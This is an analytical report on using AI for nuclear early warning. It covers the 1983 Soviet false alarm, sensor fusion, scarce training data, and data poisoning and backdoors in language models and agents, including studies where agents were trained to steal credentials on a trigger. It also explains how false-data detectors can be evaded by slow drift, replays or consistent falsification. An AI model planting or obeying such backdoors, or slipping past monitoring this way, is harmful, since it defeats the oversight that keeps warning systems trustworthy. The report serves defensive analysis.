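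Researchers call this problem "rumor propagation" or "data incest". *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014), which studies how beliefs spread through a network, says it is wrong to multiply the beliefs together as though they were independent. One remedy is to record the pedigree of every estimate, so that software can recognise data it has already used. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (2023) warns that pedigree tracking can become cumbersome in large networks. This presumably applies to NC3, which has 200 or more systems.

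Another remedy, covariance intersection, avoids the record-keeping by making no assumption about how the errors are related. For two estimates of one quantity, with variances A and B, it calculates the combined variance C from

1/C = w/A + (1 − w)/B

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. If A and B are both 1, C is also 1 whatever the weight, so a duplicate produces no false confidence. The cost is that in this simple case two truly independent estimates produce no gain either. The method also relies on each source to state its own error correctly, so it gives no protection against a sensor program that confidently reports a cloud as a missile.

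The choice between central and separate processing involves a similar trade-off. According to *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025), central fusion generally gives better estimates, while networks in which each sensor makes its own estimate are more robust but need safeguards against counting the same information more than once. A warning centre could fuse the data centrally and also show each sensor's own result on a separate display.

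### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Soviet operators had an accident much like NORAD's test-data alarm. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the commander of a radar site ran its combat computer in training mode for a visiting party official in January 1978, and the simulated Chinese attack reached the General Staff as a real alarm. In the better-known alarm of 26 September 1983, the satellite was measuring real infrared light, and nobody had inserted or altered any data.

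That night the Soviet Union's new Oko warning satellites were watching the American missile fields. A computer algorithm reported one launch and, a few minutes later, several more. It issued a "missile attack" warning, which went automatically to higher command. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the satellites' command centre, later said the system had reported the strike with the "highest" confidence (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*). His crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong.

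*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the likely cause of the warning, which was false even though the data had integrity. The satellite was looking at Montana along a line that almost grazed the earth's surface. Its designers had chosen this angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base pointed straight at the sun, as can happen near the equinox. If there were high clouds over the base, above most of the absorbing air, they would have reflected sunlight toward the satellite. Forden, Podvig and Postol present the clouds as a guess, but it is consistent with the finding, which Podvig attributes to the Soviet investigation, that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting.

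The system eventually reported five launches, probably because one cloud after another began to reflect sunlight. All five detections had the same cause, so the later ones did not confirm the first, although they appeared to. A program that treated them as independent would have raised its estimate of the probability of an attack with each one.

Petrov judged the alarm to be false, though he later said he had thought the odds were about even. He believed an American attack would begin with far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. In terms of Bayes' rule, he thought a real attack was unlikely to produce this warning. Operators could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not show a launch. The picture was a useful check because the fault was in the processing, but it came from the same satellite and would have been less help if the sensor had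 failed. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. But the radars could have detected missiles only some minutes later, so the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence when Petrov had to decide.

Accounts differ on how close the incident came to causing war. Forden and colleagues called it "all but disastrous" in 2000. Podvig, who co-wrote that assessment, now considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". He writes that higher command centres would probably have recognised the alarm as false without Petrov. At most, they could have responded by opening the channels for a launch order, and Soviet procedure then required them to wait for evidence of nuclear explosions. Podvig's later account is more persuasive because he traces the warning through the command procedure, although much of the evidence comes from memoirs and interviews. On that account,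 the delay built into Soviet procedure offered protection that a policy of launching on warning would not.

The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit to view the missile fields from a second angle. Reflections would then never affect both views at once, even though both satellites used infrared sensors. The second satellite would not have helped with a fault in software that processed both views.

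The alarm resembles what machine-learning researchers call distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. This is an analogy, because the published accounts do not say that the Soviet algorithm had learned from examples. Its designers had prepared it for ordinary reflections, but it encountered an unusual one in the first September after the military formally accepted it for service. A trained classifier would have the same difficulty if its training examples included no clouds acting as mirrors. It might also give the unfamiliar input a high score, because the score measures how closely the input resembles the categories the classifier was trained on, not necessarily how unusual the input is.

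The detected object can be unfamiliar, as well as the lighting. In January 1995, a Russian radar correctly detected a Norwegian research rocket, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. Podvig writes that the rocket was significantly larger than any previously launched from that site, and that Norway's advance notice had probably not reached the radar operators. New missile types, ageing sensors and software updates could all cause such shifts, and an adversary could try to create one deliberately. A shift is most dangerous when it affects every model at once, because it then causes a common-mode failure.

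### Would AI fusion improve the warning?

Supporters of AI fusion expect it to reduce false alarms. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other models could compare a heat signature with those of earlier launches, or recognise the unusual readings of a failing sensor. Agahi thinks detecting sensor faults would be especially valuable because technical faults have caused several false alarms. But the sensors worked correctly during the main NORAD alerts, so a program that monitored only sensors would have detected no fault.

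The other attraction of AI is speed, which Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs US bombers and land-based missiles, told a conference was "probably the most critical thing", according to Trevithick (2025) in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*. Saltini and colleagues also expect AI to confirm threats sooner and reduce false positives. But their evidence is thin. They cite a study of faults in electricity-grid equipment to support the claim that AI can combine sensor data more quickly and efficiently.

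AI could make a combined warning much more reliable, but a fault shared by the sensors would cancel the benefit. In the illustrative figures, if AI cut each sensor's own false alarms from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, two independent alarms would mean a 91% chance of a real attack instead of 9%. If the shared fault remained, that chance would still be about 0.1%. AI could also introduce a shared fault if both sensors came to depend on the same new model.

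A more reliable system may make its remaining errors harder to catch. Podvig notes that Soviet operators knew their equipment was unreliable and were inclined to dismiss odd signals. Officers who had gone years without a false alarm would have good reason to trust the next warning, even if it came from a rare fault that affected every sensor. Neuman said that AI is "only as good as the data that is fed into it" and wanted a human to make sure that the data were right, but a person who receives only the fused result can't check the data behind it.

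Earlier warning does not necessarily give leaders more time. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a 2023 study for the State Department by McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, lists longer decision time among AI's possible benefits and shorter decision time among its risks. Both are plausible, because commanders could spend the saved minutes on checking or could be expected to act sooner. Faster software also cannot make a missile rise above a radar's horizon any earlier. Forden and colleagues (2000) wrote that the Soviet satellites were meant to extend the warning from 15 minutes to perhaps 30. Podvig (2025) argues that the satellites could confirm an attack but could not lengthen the time for a decision, because the country had no forward radars. Both claims can be true if leaders had to wait for the radars before they could rely on the satellites.

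The Pentagon has begun to seek such software. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for proposals that closed in September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) asked companies for AI that fuses radar, satellite imagery, video and classified reports on space and missile threats. New data must reach the display within five seconds, and preferably within two. The software's results would go to both human operators and automated command-and-control workflows, though the notice does not mention ITW/AA. DIU requires confidence scores, transparent reasoning and data provenance, which would help software recognise when the same source appears more than once. A record of better accuracy than existing systems and validation on representative test cases would count in a bidder's favour, but neither is required. DIU does not ask bidders to measure errors that their sources share.

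Testers could replay years of archived sensor data through the present system and the proposed one, without telling either team which periods contained launches, and count the false alarms and missed launches. Unlike NORAD's replay of the gyrocopter flight, this test would include long periods in which nothing happened. It should report how often both sensor channels were wrong together, which would be the most useful evidence and cannot be calculated from their separate error rates. Testers could also deliberately corrupt a shared clock or a common piece of software and check whether the second sensor still contradicted the first.

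Other tests would have to leave whole categories of event, such as equinox reflections or a new type of rocket, out of the training data and then present them to the model. A model that gives these events low confidence or flags them for human review would be safer than one that confidently misclassifies them. Calibration is harder to test. Engineers can check a model's scores against space launches and missile tests, but they have no real nuclear missile attacks to show whether a score of 90% is accurate.

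Exercises with warning officers would settle whether AI fusion saves time. One group would see only the fused display, and another would also see each sensor's separate result. Both would receive a mix of true and false warnings. If the first group decided faster but accepted more of the false warnings, AI fusion would have saved time but weakened the check that worked in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

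## Training data that are scarce, simulated or poisoned

No country has fired a nuclear missile at another, so a model built to recognise such an attack has no real examples to learn from. Engineers have to train it on substitutes. Missile tests produce real infrared and radar signals, but they usually involve one or a few missiles, fired in peacetime from a known range. Space launches are much more common, but their rockets accelerate to orbital speed, which missiles do not reach. Conventional missile attacks in recent wars have provided real salvoes, mostly of shorter-range weapons. Exercises leave records of how officers and networks behave in scripted conditions. Simulation can generate any number of attacks, but only of the kinds its designers think of.

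Training data are scarce for more than the launch itself. McDonnell and colleagues point out that crises and wars are rare and differ from one another, so most of the available data come from peacetime. In one of their examples, a decision-support model learns that a massive cyberattack could warrant a nuclear response. In a war that has already caused thousands of casualties, an adversary might choose a cyberattack over a missile strike to calm the conflict, and the model could then recommend nuclear retaliation. The example is hypothetical, but more peacetime data would not fix the problem it illustrates.

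Scarcity also limits what a perfect test score can show. A model with a true miss rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of detecting n launches in a row, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A model that detects 300 out of 300 real launches could therefore still have a miss rate of 1%. A million simulated launches without a miss would lower that upper limit to 3 in a million, but only for missiles that behave like the simulated ones.

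### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator of missile attacks contains equations for engine heat, atmospheric absorption and sensor noise. It also contains a scenario, in which someone has chosen how many missiles are launched, from where and in what order. The training data of any nuclear-warning model would be classified, so the effect of these choices on a real system can only be inferred.

In 1983, Petrov expected any American attack to involve far more than five missiles. If the designers of a simulator shared that belief, all their simulated attacks would be large, and a model trained on them might learn to dismiss five launches as a false alarm. Although correct in 1983, that response would be wrong if an adversary opened with a small strike on command posts. Testing the model on data from the same simulator would not reveal the problem, because the test attacks would all be large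 too.

A model can also learn to distinguish simulated data from real data instead of learning to detect launches. If the launches in a training set are simulated, the recordings without launches are real, and the simulated readings are slightly cleaner, the model can score almost perfectly by separating clean readings from noisy ones. It might then miss a real launch, because all live readings are noisy.

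Real images can mislead a model in a similar way. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), a paper on fooling networks that recognise targets in radar images, cites earlier work that found that biases in such images encourage the networks to rely on background clutter. If most pictures of one vehicle come from the same field, a network can use the field to help identify the vehicle, and its test scores stay high as long as the test pictures come from that field too.

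Engineers can reduce these effects by inserting simulated launches into real recordings, varying the assumed values widely, and asking a separate team to write a second simulator. The most informative test would still use real launches that neither team had seen, but setting launches aside for testing leaves fewer for training.

### Faults that need no adversary

Ordinary labelling errors do more damage when the event is rare. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 events, of which 100 are launches, and staff label them correctly 99% of the time. They will label 99 of the launches correctly but also label 99 of the 9,900 other events as launches. Half of the events labelled as launches in the model's training data will then be something else.

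Missing records of where data came from can cause the same kind of error. In March 1980, test data were twice mistaken for real data in the American warning system. If an archive had stored those data without recording their origin, a model later trained on it could learn from them as genuine detections.

Intelligence also goes out of date. A model trained on five-year-old data about a rival's missiles may not recognise their replacements, and one trained on the usual movements of the rival's submarines may raise an alarm when a new base changes the routine. Retraining on recent data helps, but new weapons have the fewest recordings.

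Selective collection is harder to notice because every record may be correct. Intelligence agencies point their sensors at places they already consider dangerous, so an archive is likely to contain much about known missile fields and little about anywhere else. Records are selected again when they are stored. NORAD's old methods left nearly all of the North Warning System's data unanalysed. If an archive kept only the events that older software had flagged, a new model would learn to reproduce that software's judgement, including what it overlooked.

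### Kinds of poisoning

An adversary can deliberately cause similar faults through data poisoning, which means altering the data a model learns from so that it later behaves wrongly. The standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025), groups poisoning attacks largely by the attacker's goal.

An availability attack lowers a model's overall accuracy until nobody can rely on it. In an early case that NIST recounts, researchers added long runs of words from legitimate e-mail to spam messages, and a filter trained on them began to block legitimate mail. The equivalent in a warning centre would be a model that raised so many false alarms that officers ignored it. Such attacks are usually the easiest to detect, because they show up in standard measures of accuracy.

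Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how this general damage grows with the amount of poison. They trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether a share ε of the training text was corrupted, and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law:

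Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here C and a are constants fitted to the results, although both changed with the size of the model and the length of training. The exponent a determines how much a partial clean-up helps. Removing nine tenths of the poison cuts the damage to a hundredth if a is 2, but only to about a third if a is 0.5.

Halder and colleagues proved that the exponent a would normally be 2 if the damage varied smoothly with the share of poison, but their experiments gave fractional values. In a simple regression model where rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information, they found that the exponent depended on how plentiful the data were. For one plausible setting of that model, removing nine tenths of the poison reduces the damage about 32-fold when data are ample, but less than fivefold when there are only about as many examples as quantities to learn. A regression model is very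 different from a missile classifier, but the result suggests that removing poison may reduce the damage less where data are scarce.

A targeted attack changes the model's answer only in a few chosen cases. An attacker might, for example, mislabel recordings of one type of missile as space launches. NIST calls these attacks "notoriously challenging" to defend against. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker can supply examples but not choose their labels, which is more realistic where somebody else does the labelling.

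A backdoor attack teaches the model to respond to a trigger. In 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels on those images. The resulting classifier put any image with the patch into the category the researchers chose. The trigger can also be a physical object. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) describes a face-recognition system that identified anyone wearing a particular pair of reading glasses as the same chosen person, while a different pair had no effect. According to *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), researchers have also planted backdoors in classifiers of satellite images by adding a pattern to pictures of land use and changing the labels.

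Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the test data do not contain the trigger. As *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) explains, the poisoned model has a low error rate both on its training data and on new, clean data. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, warns that such poisoning could stay "dormant" until a crisis. That possibility matters more for nuclear warning than for most uses of AI, since a warning model might run for years before the event it is meant to detect.

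### How much poison is enough

Much of the earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That would make the largest models the hardest to poison, because they learn from the most text. Work published in 2023 had already shown that some large public collections were cheap to alter. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, at about $60. The collection lists web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the compilers have looked at it.

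In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published a direct test of the assumption about percentages, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model normally learned from about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text, each containing ordinary prose, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They repeated every combination three times, training 72 models in all.

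Models of every size tested learned from 250 poisoned documents to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Studies from 2026 planted more complicated behaviour. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned language models (trained them further for a particular purpose) on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught them to refuse harmful requests. The study altered 2% of those 4,500 so that a trigger phrase led to a harmful answer. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents (language models that can run commands on a computer) to send a user's credentials to an outsider once the system date reached 2026. They made 161 further runs with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples.

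In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens used to pretrain three language models. They then trained the models to act as agents, using only clean data, and tested whether the agents would run an outsider's program when they encountered the trigger.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
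| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger phrase | 250 | Worked at all four model sizes |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Harmful answer after a trigger phrase | About 90 | Worked on over 90% of prompts with the trigger |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Theft of credentials from a set date | 25 to 3,181 | Never took hold below 750; often did from about 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues | Running an outsider's program | About 500,000 | Worked on 92.7% of prompts with an everyday trigger and 10.5% with a rare one |

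The figures for Hu and colleagues come from their largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. A prompt counts as a success if the agent ran the program in at least one of 32 attempts. The number of documents is an estimate based on their statement that 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of the text.

The counts range from 90 to about half a million, so 250 is not a general threshold. The figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into a product. Hu and colleagues did, and their attack was much weaker at low doses. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, it worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run.

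The finding that clean data barely dilute the poison is better supported. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. Similarly, Pallakonda and colleagues found that a data set in which nearly half the examples were poisoned produced no backdoor if it contained too few poisoned examples. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, however, the backdoor often fired without its trigger, which would make it easier to notice.

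Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. Four of Pallakonda and colleagues' runs differed only in their random starting values and ended with almost the same training error, but one of the resulting agents obeyed the trigger 23% of the time and another 99.7%. A developer watching the training error would have seen nothing unusual in either.

### Small classifiers and secret data

None of these experiments used a warning system or anything similar. A model that sorts infrared signals might have thousands or millions of parameters instead of billions, and it would learn from a closed archive. Hu and colleagues found that success with the everyday trigger rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as their models grew. This is weak evidence that a small warning model would be safer, because their smallest model was still a language model with 600 million parameters, and theory suggests the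 opposite trend for much simpler models.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned record can be enough to plant a backdoor in a linear classifier or a simple neural network. The attacker needs to know some general facts, such as the size of the training set and the range of the data, but not the individual records. When each record contains many measurements, there are usually some combinations of measurements that ordinary records almost never show. An extreme record with such a combination can therefore change how the classifier responds to it without disturbing the classifier's ordinary answers. Attacks on small public data sets, including collections of spam and handwritten digits, succeeded every time.

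Peinemann and colleagues did not examine whether a filter would catch the record. A check against a sensor's physical limits might well catch a very extreme one. But under their formula the record can be less extreme when the training set is smaller, and for the real data sets it could be much less extreme than the formula's worst case.

The small size of a military archive makes poisoned records easier to find. If an attack needed 250 of them, they would make up 5% of an archive of 5,000, and analysts could inspect every record by hand. But the poisoned share of the whole archive can understate the effect of an attack when one category is rare. If 100 of the 5,000 records were launches, an attacker who relabelled five of them would change only 0.1% of the archive but 5% of the launch records.

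Experts disagree about how easily an attacker could reach the training data. NIST describes poisoning as difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. Hershkovitz argues that the barrier is often lower than for conventional cyber operations, since an attacker may only need to put corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it. Both can be right, because Hershkovitz's main cases concern a public chatbot, open web data, an influence network and a research study of drug dosing. NIST's view is more persuasive for a classified archive of sensor data.

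Keeping training data classified does not rule out poisoning. Souly and colleagues note that developers often obtain fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. An adversary could also infiltrate the teams that label sensor data or write simulators. A developer might also start from a public model that somebody has already tampered with.

The adversary also controls part of what the sensors record. NIST describes attack detectors in industrial plants, which engineers often retrain on recent operating data because the plant's normal signals drift. An attacker can imitate faulty sensor signals during retraining, so that the detector learns to accept them and later misses a real attack. By analogy, a state could repeat an unusual movement of its missile forces until a rival's model classified it as routine. This would be a form of clean-label poisoning, since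 no attack had followed the movements and their labels would be correct, and it would require no access to any computer.

The real attacks that NIST lists exploited this kind of updating. In 2016, users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which learned from them, within 24 hours. Attackers sent millions of e-mails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted misleading samples to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software. A warning model that engineers retrain only occasionally, after reviewing the new data, would be less exposed to such attacks than one that updates continuously, but would adapt more slowly to new missiles.

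A backdoor normally requires the attacker to place the trigger in the model's live input as well as in its training data. NIST treats this requirement as a distinguishing feature of backdoor attacks, and it would be a serious obstacle in a closed warning system. The newer experiments show that the attacker does not always have to place the trigger in the live input. Pallakonda and colleagues used the date as the trigger, and Hu and colleagues' everyday trigger was a company's name in a file path, which would appear in normal work. Whether an attacker could plant an equally convenient trigger in sensor data is unknown.

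Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because only the few people with clearance and time can examine a classified data set, while many independent researchers examine a popular public one. Hidden errors, accidental or deliberate, would be especially serious in a simulator that the infrared and radar models shared.

### Finding and removing poison

Filtering is the most direct defence against poisoned data. Software looks for training records that differ from the rest, or groups records by how the model represents them internally and isolates any suspicious group. NIST reports that this works better when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large part of the data than against small, stealthy attacks. In a warning archive, a filter that discards outliers might also remove records of real launches, because they are rare and different from everything else.

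A filter has to remove nearly all the poisoned documents to stop a backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' tests with the rare trigger, cutting the number of poisoned documents 200-fold, equivalent to filtering out 99.5% of them, reduced the attack's success from 20.0% of prompts to 1.4%. These were single runs and the exact figures are noisy, since the attack succeeded slightly less often with an intermediate number of poisoned documents than with the lowest number. Filtering is harder still because the most effective poisoned documents looked ordinary and stated the trigger and the response as a fact.

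Engineers can also compare new data with a subset they trust. In one method, they train the model with and without each new record and reject the record if it makes the model less accurate on the trusted data. This can catch availability attacks but may miss backdoors, which are designed to leave accuracy on clean data unchanged. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored 58.5% on general tests, while the clean model scored 58.3%. For nuclear warning, the trusted set should also include data from real launches, which are scarce.

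Other methods search the finished model for a backdoor. Some try to reconstruct the trigger by looking for a small change that makes the model put many different inputs in one category. NIST notes that these methods generally assume the trigger is a fixed pattern, so they can miss one that varies or depends on the input's meaning. Another approach trains a second model to tell clean models from poisoned ones, but this requires thousands of example models.

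Pallakonda and colleagues had more success with their agents. One method made the agent's output more random, which sometimes brought out the hidden command without the trigger. Another compared the agent's parameters with those of a clean model trained in the same way. A third checked every command before it ran. In the test, it caught all the malicious commands, although these were identical, and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones.

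Checking actions would help less with a warning classifier, because a false report of a launch looks just like a true one, whereas an order to upload credentials is suspicious in itself. Officers would again need independent sensor data to expose the false report.

Further training on clean data has had mixed results in removing backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. In Hu and colleagues' study, the largest model's response to the everyday trigger hardly changed over successive stages of clean training (92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7%). These results do not conflict, because the two teams planted different behaviours and used different kinds of clean training. However, a developer could not safely assume that retraining had removed a backdoor.

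Small classifiers are easier to recover from poisoning because engineers can discard the model and train a new one from scratch, but they still have to know which records to leave out. NIST describes forensic methods that trace a bad output back to the training records responsible, but these start only after someone has noticed a poisoning attack. In nuclear warning, the first visible sign of poisoning might be a false alarm in a crisis or a failure to detect a launch.

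Hershkovitz advises organisations to assume that some poisoning will occur and to prepare to work under that uncertainty. One technical way to prepare is to divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote, which limits what each poisoned record can affect. If 50 models vote 40 to 10 that there has been no launch, an attacker would have to change 15 votes to produce a tie. Each record influences only one model, so 14 poisoned records could not change the result, whatever they contained. NIST lists methods of this type among its "certified defenses". These methods need plenty of data, however. If an archive contained 100 real launches, each of the 50 models would have two to learn from.

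## How inputs can be manipulated while a model is in use

An adversary can cause a model trained on sound data to produce wrong outputs by manipulating its inputs while it is in use. Unlike poisoning during training, this leaves the model unchanged, so inspecting its parameters would not reveal the attack. The table lists the main points of attack, which are inferred from how such systems generally work because real NC3 equipment is classified.

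| Point of attack | What the adversary needs | What the operator would probably see | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A way to put deceptive signals in front of it | An ordinary detection, or nothing | A sensor that uses a different physical principle |
| Data in transit | Access to the link or to a device at either end | A healthy sensor reporting plausible values | The sensor's own record, sent by another route |
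| Image or signal classifier | Control over something the model will examine, and usually some knowledge of the model | A clear image with a wrong label or a low score | A person examining the image, or another kind of sensor |
| Language model | A way to place text in a document the model will read | A fluent summary with something missing or softened | The original documents |
| Reference database | Permission to edit it, or control of a source that feeds it | A correct reading with a wrong explanation | An older copy, or the office that supplied the entry |

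The published measurements of input manipulation come from other fields, such as reactor monitoring, aerial photography and office software. They are useful only as analogies, because their success rates do not apply to a warning system.

### Deceptive signals and altered readings

An attacker can deceive a sensor without access to a computer. A decoy can give off heat like a real target, and a transmitter can imitate radar echoes. These methods may produce a false object or a wrong position, or hide a real object among false ones. The sensor accurately records the signals that reach it, so the data have integrity even though they are misleading. This was also true in 1983, when sunlight caused a false alarm from the Soviet satellite.

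Dual phenomenology makes a false attack much harder to stage, because the infrared and radar signals have to match in place and time. It gives less protection against an adversary who wants to hide a real attack, because defeating one sensor is enough to prevent confirmation. If an adversary has a 10% chance of deceiving each of two independent sensors, the chance of deceiving both is 1%, but the chance of deceiving at least one is 19%. If only one sensor were deceived, officers would still see the other's warning, but they might take it for a false alarm.

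To alter data after they leave the sensor, an adversary needs access to the link or to equipment at either end, and usually the keys as well if the link is encrypted. The adversary could change values, delay them or resend old ones. Resending old values, which engineers call a replay attack, is hard to recognise because every value is a genuine reading from an earlier time.

### Tests with reactor data

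Two American studies have measured how well software detects such falsified readings. Both used data from civil nuclear facilities. Like missile warning systems, these facilities have many linked sensors, but the two otherwise have little in common.

In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) took 30 days of readings from 214 sensors and control settings at an Argonne National Laboratory test facility. The facility circulates liquid sodium, as some advanced reactors do, but contains no radioactive material. The researchers altered copies of the readings to imitate 15 attacks, each at five strengths, and tested whether four detection methods could distinguish the altered data from the originals, making 300 experiments in all.

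The study reports its results as AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. This equals the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered sample a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Operators can tolerate few false alarms, and a detector with a high AUC can still miss many altered samples when false alarms are kept low. The last column of the table, which is an illustration and not a result from the study, shows the share of altered samples a detector would catch if it also flagged 1% of normal ones. It assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

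| Simulated attack | AUC | Illustrative share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of precision, with added noise ("trust decay") | 0.592 | 2% |
| Realistic data transplanted from another facility | 0.611 | 3% |
| Replay of old readings | 0.643 | 4% |
| Coordinated changes at several sites | 0.739 | 8% |
| Temperature spikes | 0.812 | 14% |
| Readings that violate physical laws | 0.903 | 31% |

Of the four detection methods Blakely and colleagues tested, one designed to notice sudden statistical changes had the highest average AUC (0.785), and a neural network that tried to reconstruct normal data had the lowest (0.580). The paper's abstract calls the coordinated attack the easiest to detect, but the results section gives higher scores for the last two attacks in the table. The scores for each attack appear to be averages over all four methods, so the best method may have scored higher.

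They attribute the coordinated attack's higher score to its breadth, since false data is hard to keep coherent across many sensors. By analogy, an adversary trying to simulate a large missile attack would have to get more details right than one trying to hide or shift a single track. Making the attacks stronger did little to make most of them easier to detect, and two became slightly harder to detect.

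The second study used PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University with fully digital controls. In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data*, Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on data from normal operation to predict the neutron count, a measure of the reactor's power, five seconds ahead. Their software raised an alarm if the average difference between the reported and predicted counts was too large over either 5 or 60 seconds.

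For the attack, the team inserted recordings of a shutdown into data from a reactor running at high power, falsifying one, two or five of the eight signals. The detector caught about 81% of the falsified points. It mostly missed the start of each attack, when the inserted data still looked like normal operation before the false shutdown began. It classified about 93% of points correctly when the genuine readings before each attack were included, and it raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal points.

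In the hardest version, the attack falsified the neutron count, its rate of change and the positions of three control rods so that all five signals showed the reactor shutting down. It did not alter the three signals that report whether each rod is moving. Those signals showed no movement while the reported positions changed, and a simple rule caught this contradiction in 94% of the points already flagged as suspicious. The rule worked only because Dahm and colleagues had assumed that the adversary would not falsify the movement signals too.

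### Slow changes and consistent lies

A detector has to ignore ordinary noise, so it can miss a slow change. Suppose a sensor's readings normally vary by about 1 unit, and the detector compares each reading with the average of the past hour. A sudden jump of 10 units is obvious. If an adversary instead adds 0.01 units a minute, the reading will be wrong by 10 units after about 17 hours. But because the hourly average rises too, the false data will never put the reading more than about 0.3 units above it.

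Comparing readings with a fixed reference would expose the drift, but it would also raise alarms as sensors aged or seasons changed. Averaging over longer periods makes small errors easier to see but delays the warning. The trust-decay attack in the Argonne study was similarly hard to detect because it resembled a sensor wearing out. Dahm and colleagues left slow drift for future work, so their 93% result does not cover it.

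Consistency checks have a more basic limit, which better statistics cannot remove. A detector of the Purdue type calculates

r = |reported value − predicted value|

and raises an alarm when r exceeds a threshold. The true value does not appear in the formula. If an adversary sends values close to the prediction, r stays small however far they are from the truth. If the adversary also falsifies the readings on which the prediction is based, the prediction itself will follow the false story. Dahm and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Mo and Sinopoli that a common type of fault detector can, over time, raise hardly more alarms during a replay attack than without one.

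They argue that false data very close to the truth would do no harm and so need not be detected. That is reasonable for a reactor with wide safety margins, but less reassuring for a warning system, where a small change could move an event across an alert threshold. The remedy in both cases is a measurement that the adversary does not control.

### Adversarial examples in overhead imagery

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a trained model give a wrong answer. These inputs are possible because a model does not necessarily rely on the features people use. A pattern that looks meaningless to a person can change the model's score for "vehicle" more than a missing wheel would.

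The difficulty of manipulating an image depends heavily on the attacker's access. Someone who can edit the file after the camera has taken the picture can adjust individual pixels to suit that one picture, but someone who can only paint or cover an object needs a pattern that survives printing, weather, distance and changes of angle. Two studies of vehicles seen from above show how much harder it is to alter the object than the file.

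Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, designed patterns with full knowledge of the detector they were attacking. The patterns cut the detector's accuracy from 56% to 6% when pasted digitally onto car roofs. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20%, so covering part of the roof accounted for most of the fall. They then printed the patterns, put them on or around real cars, and filmed the cars from about 40 and 60 metres. The detector's average confidence in detecting the vehicles fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. Whether it would have missed a vehicle depends on the confidence threshold its operator had set.

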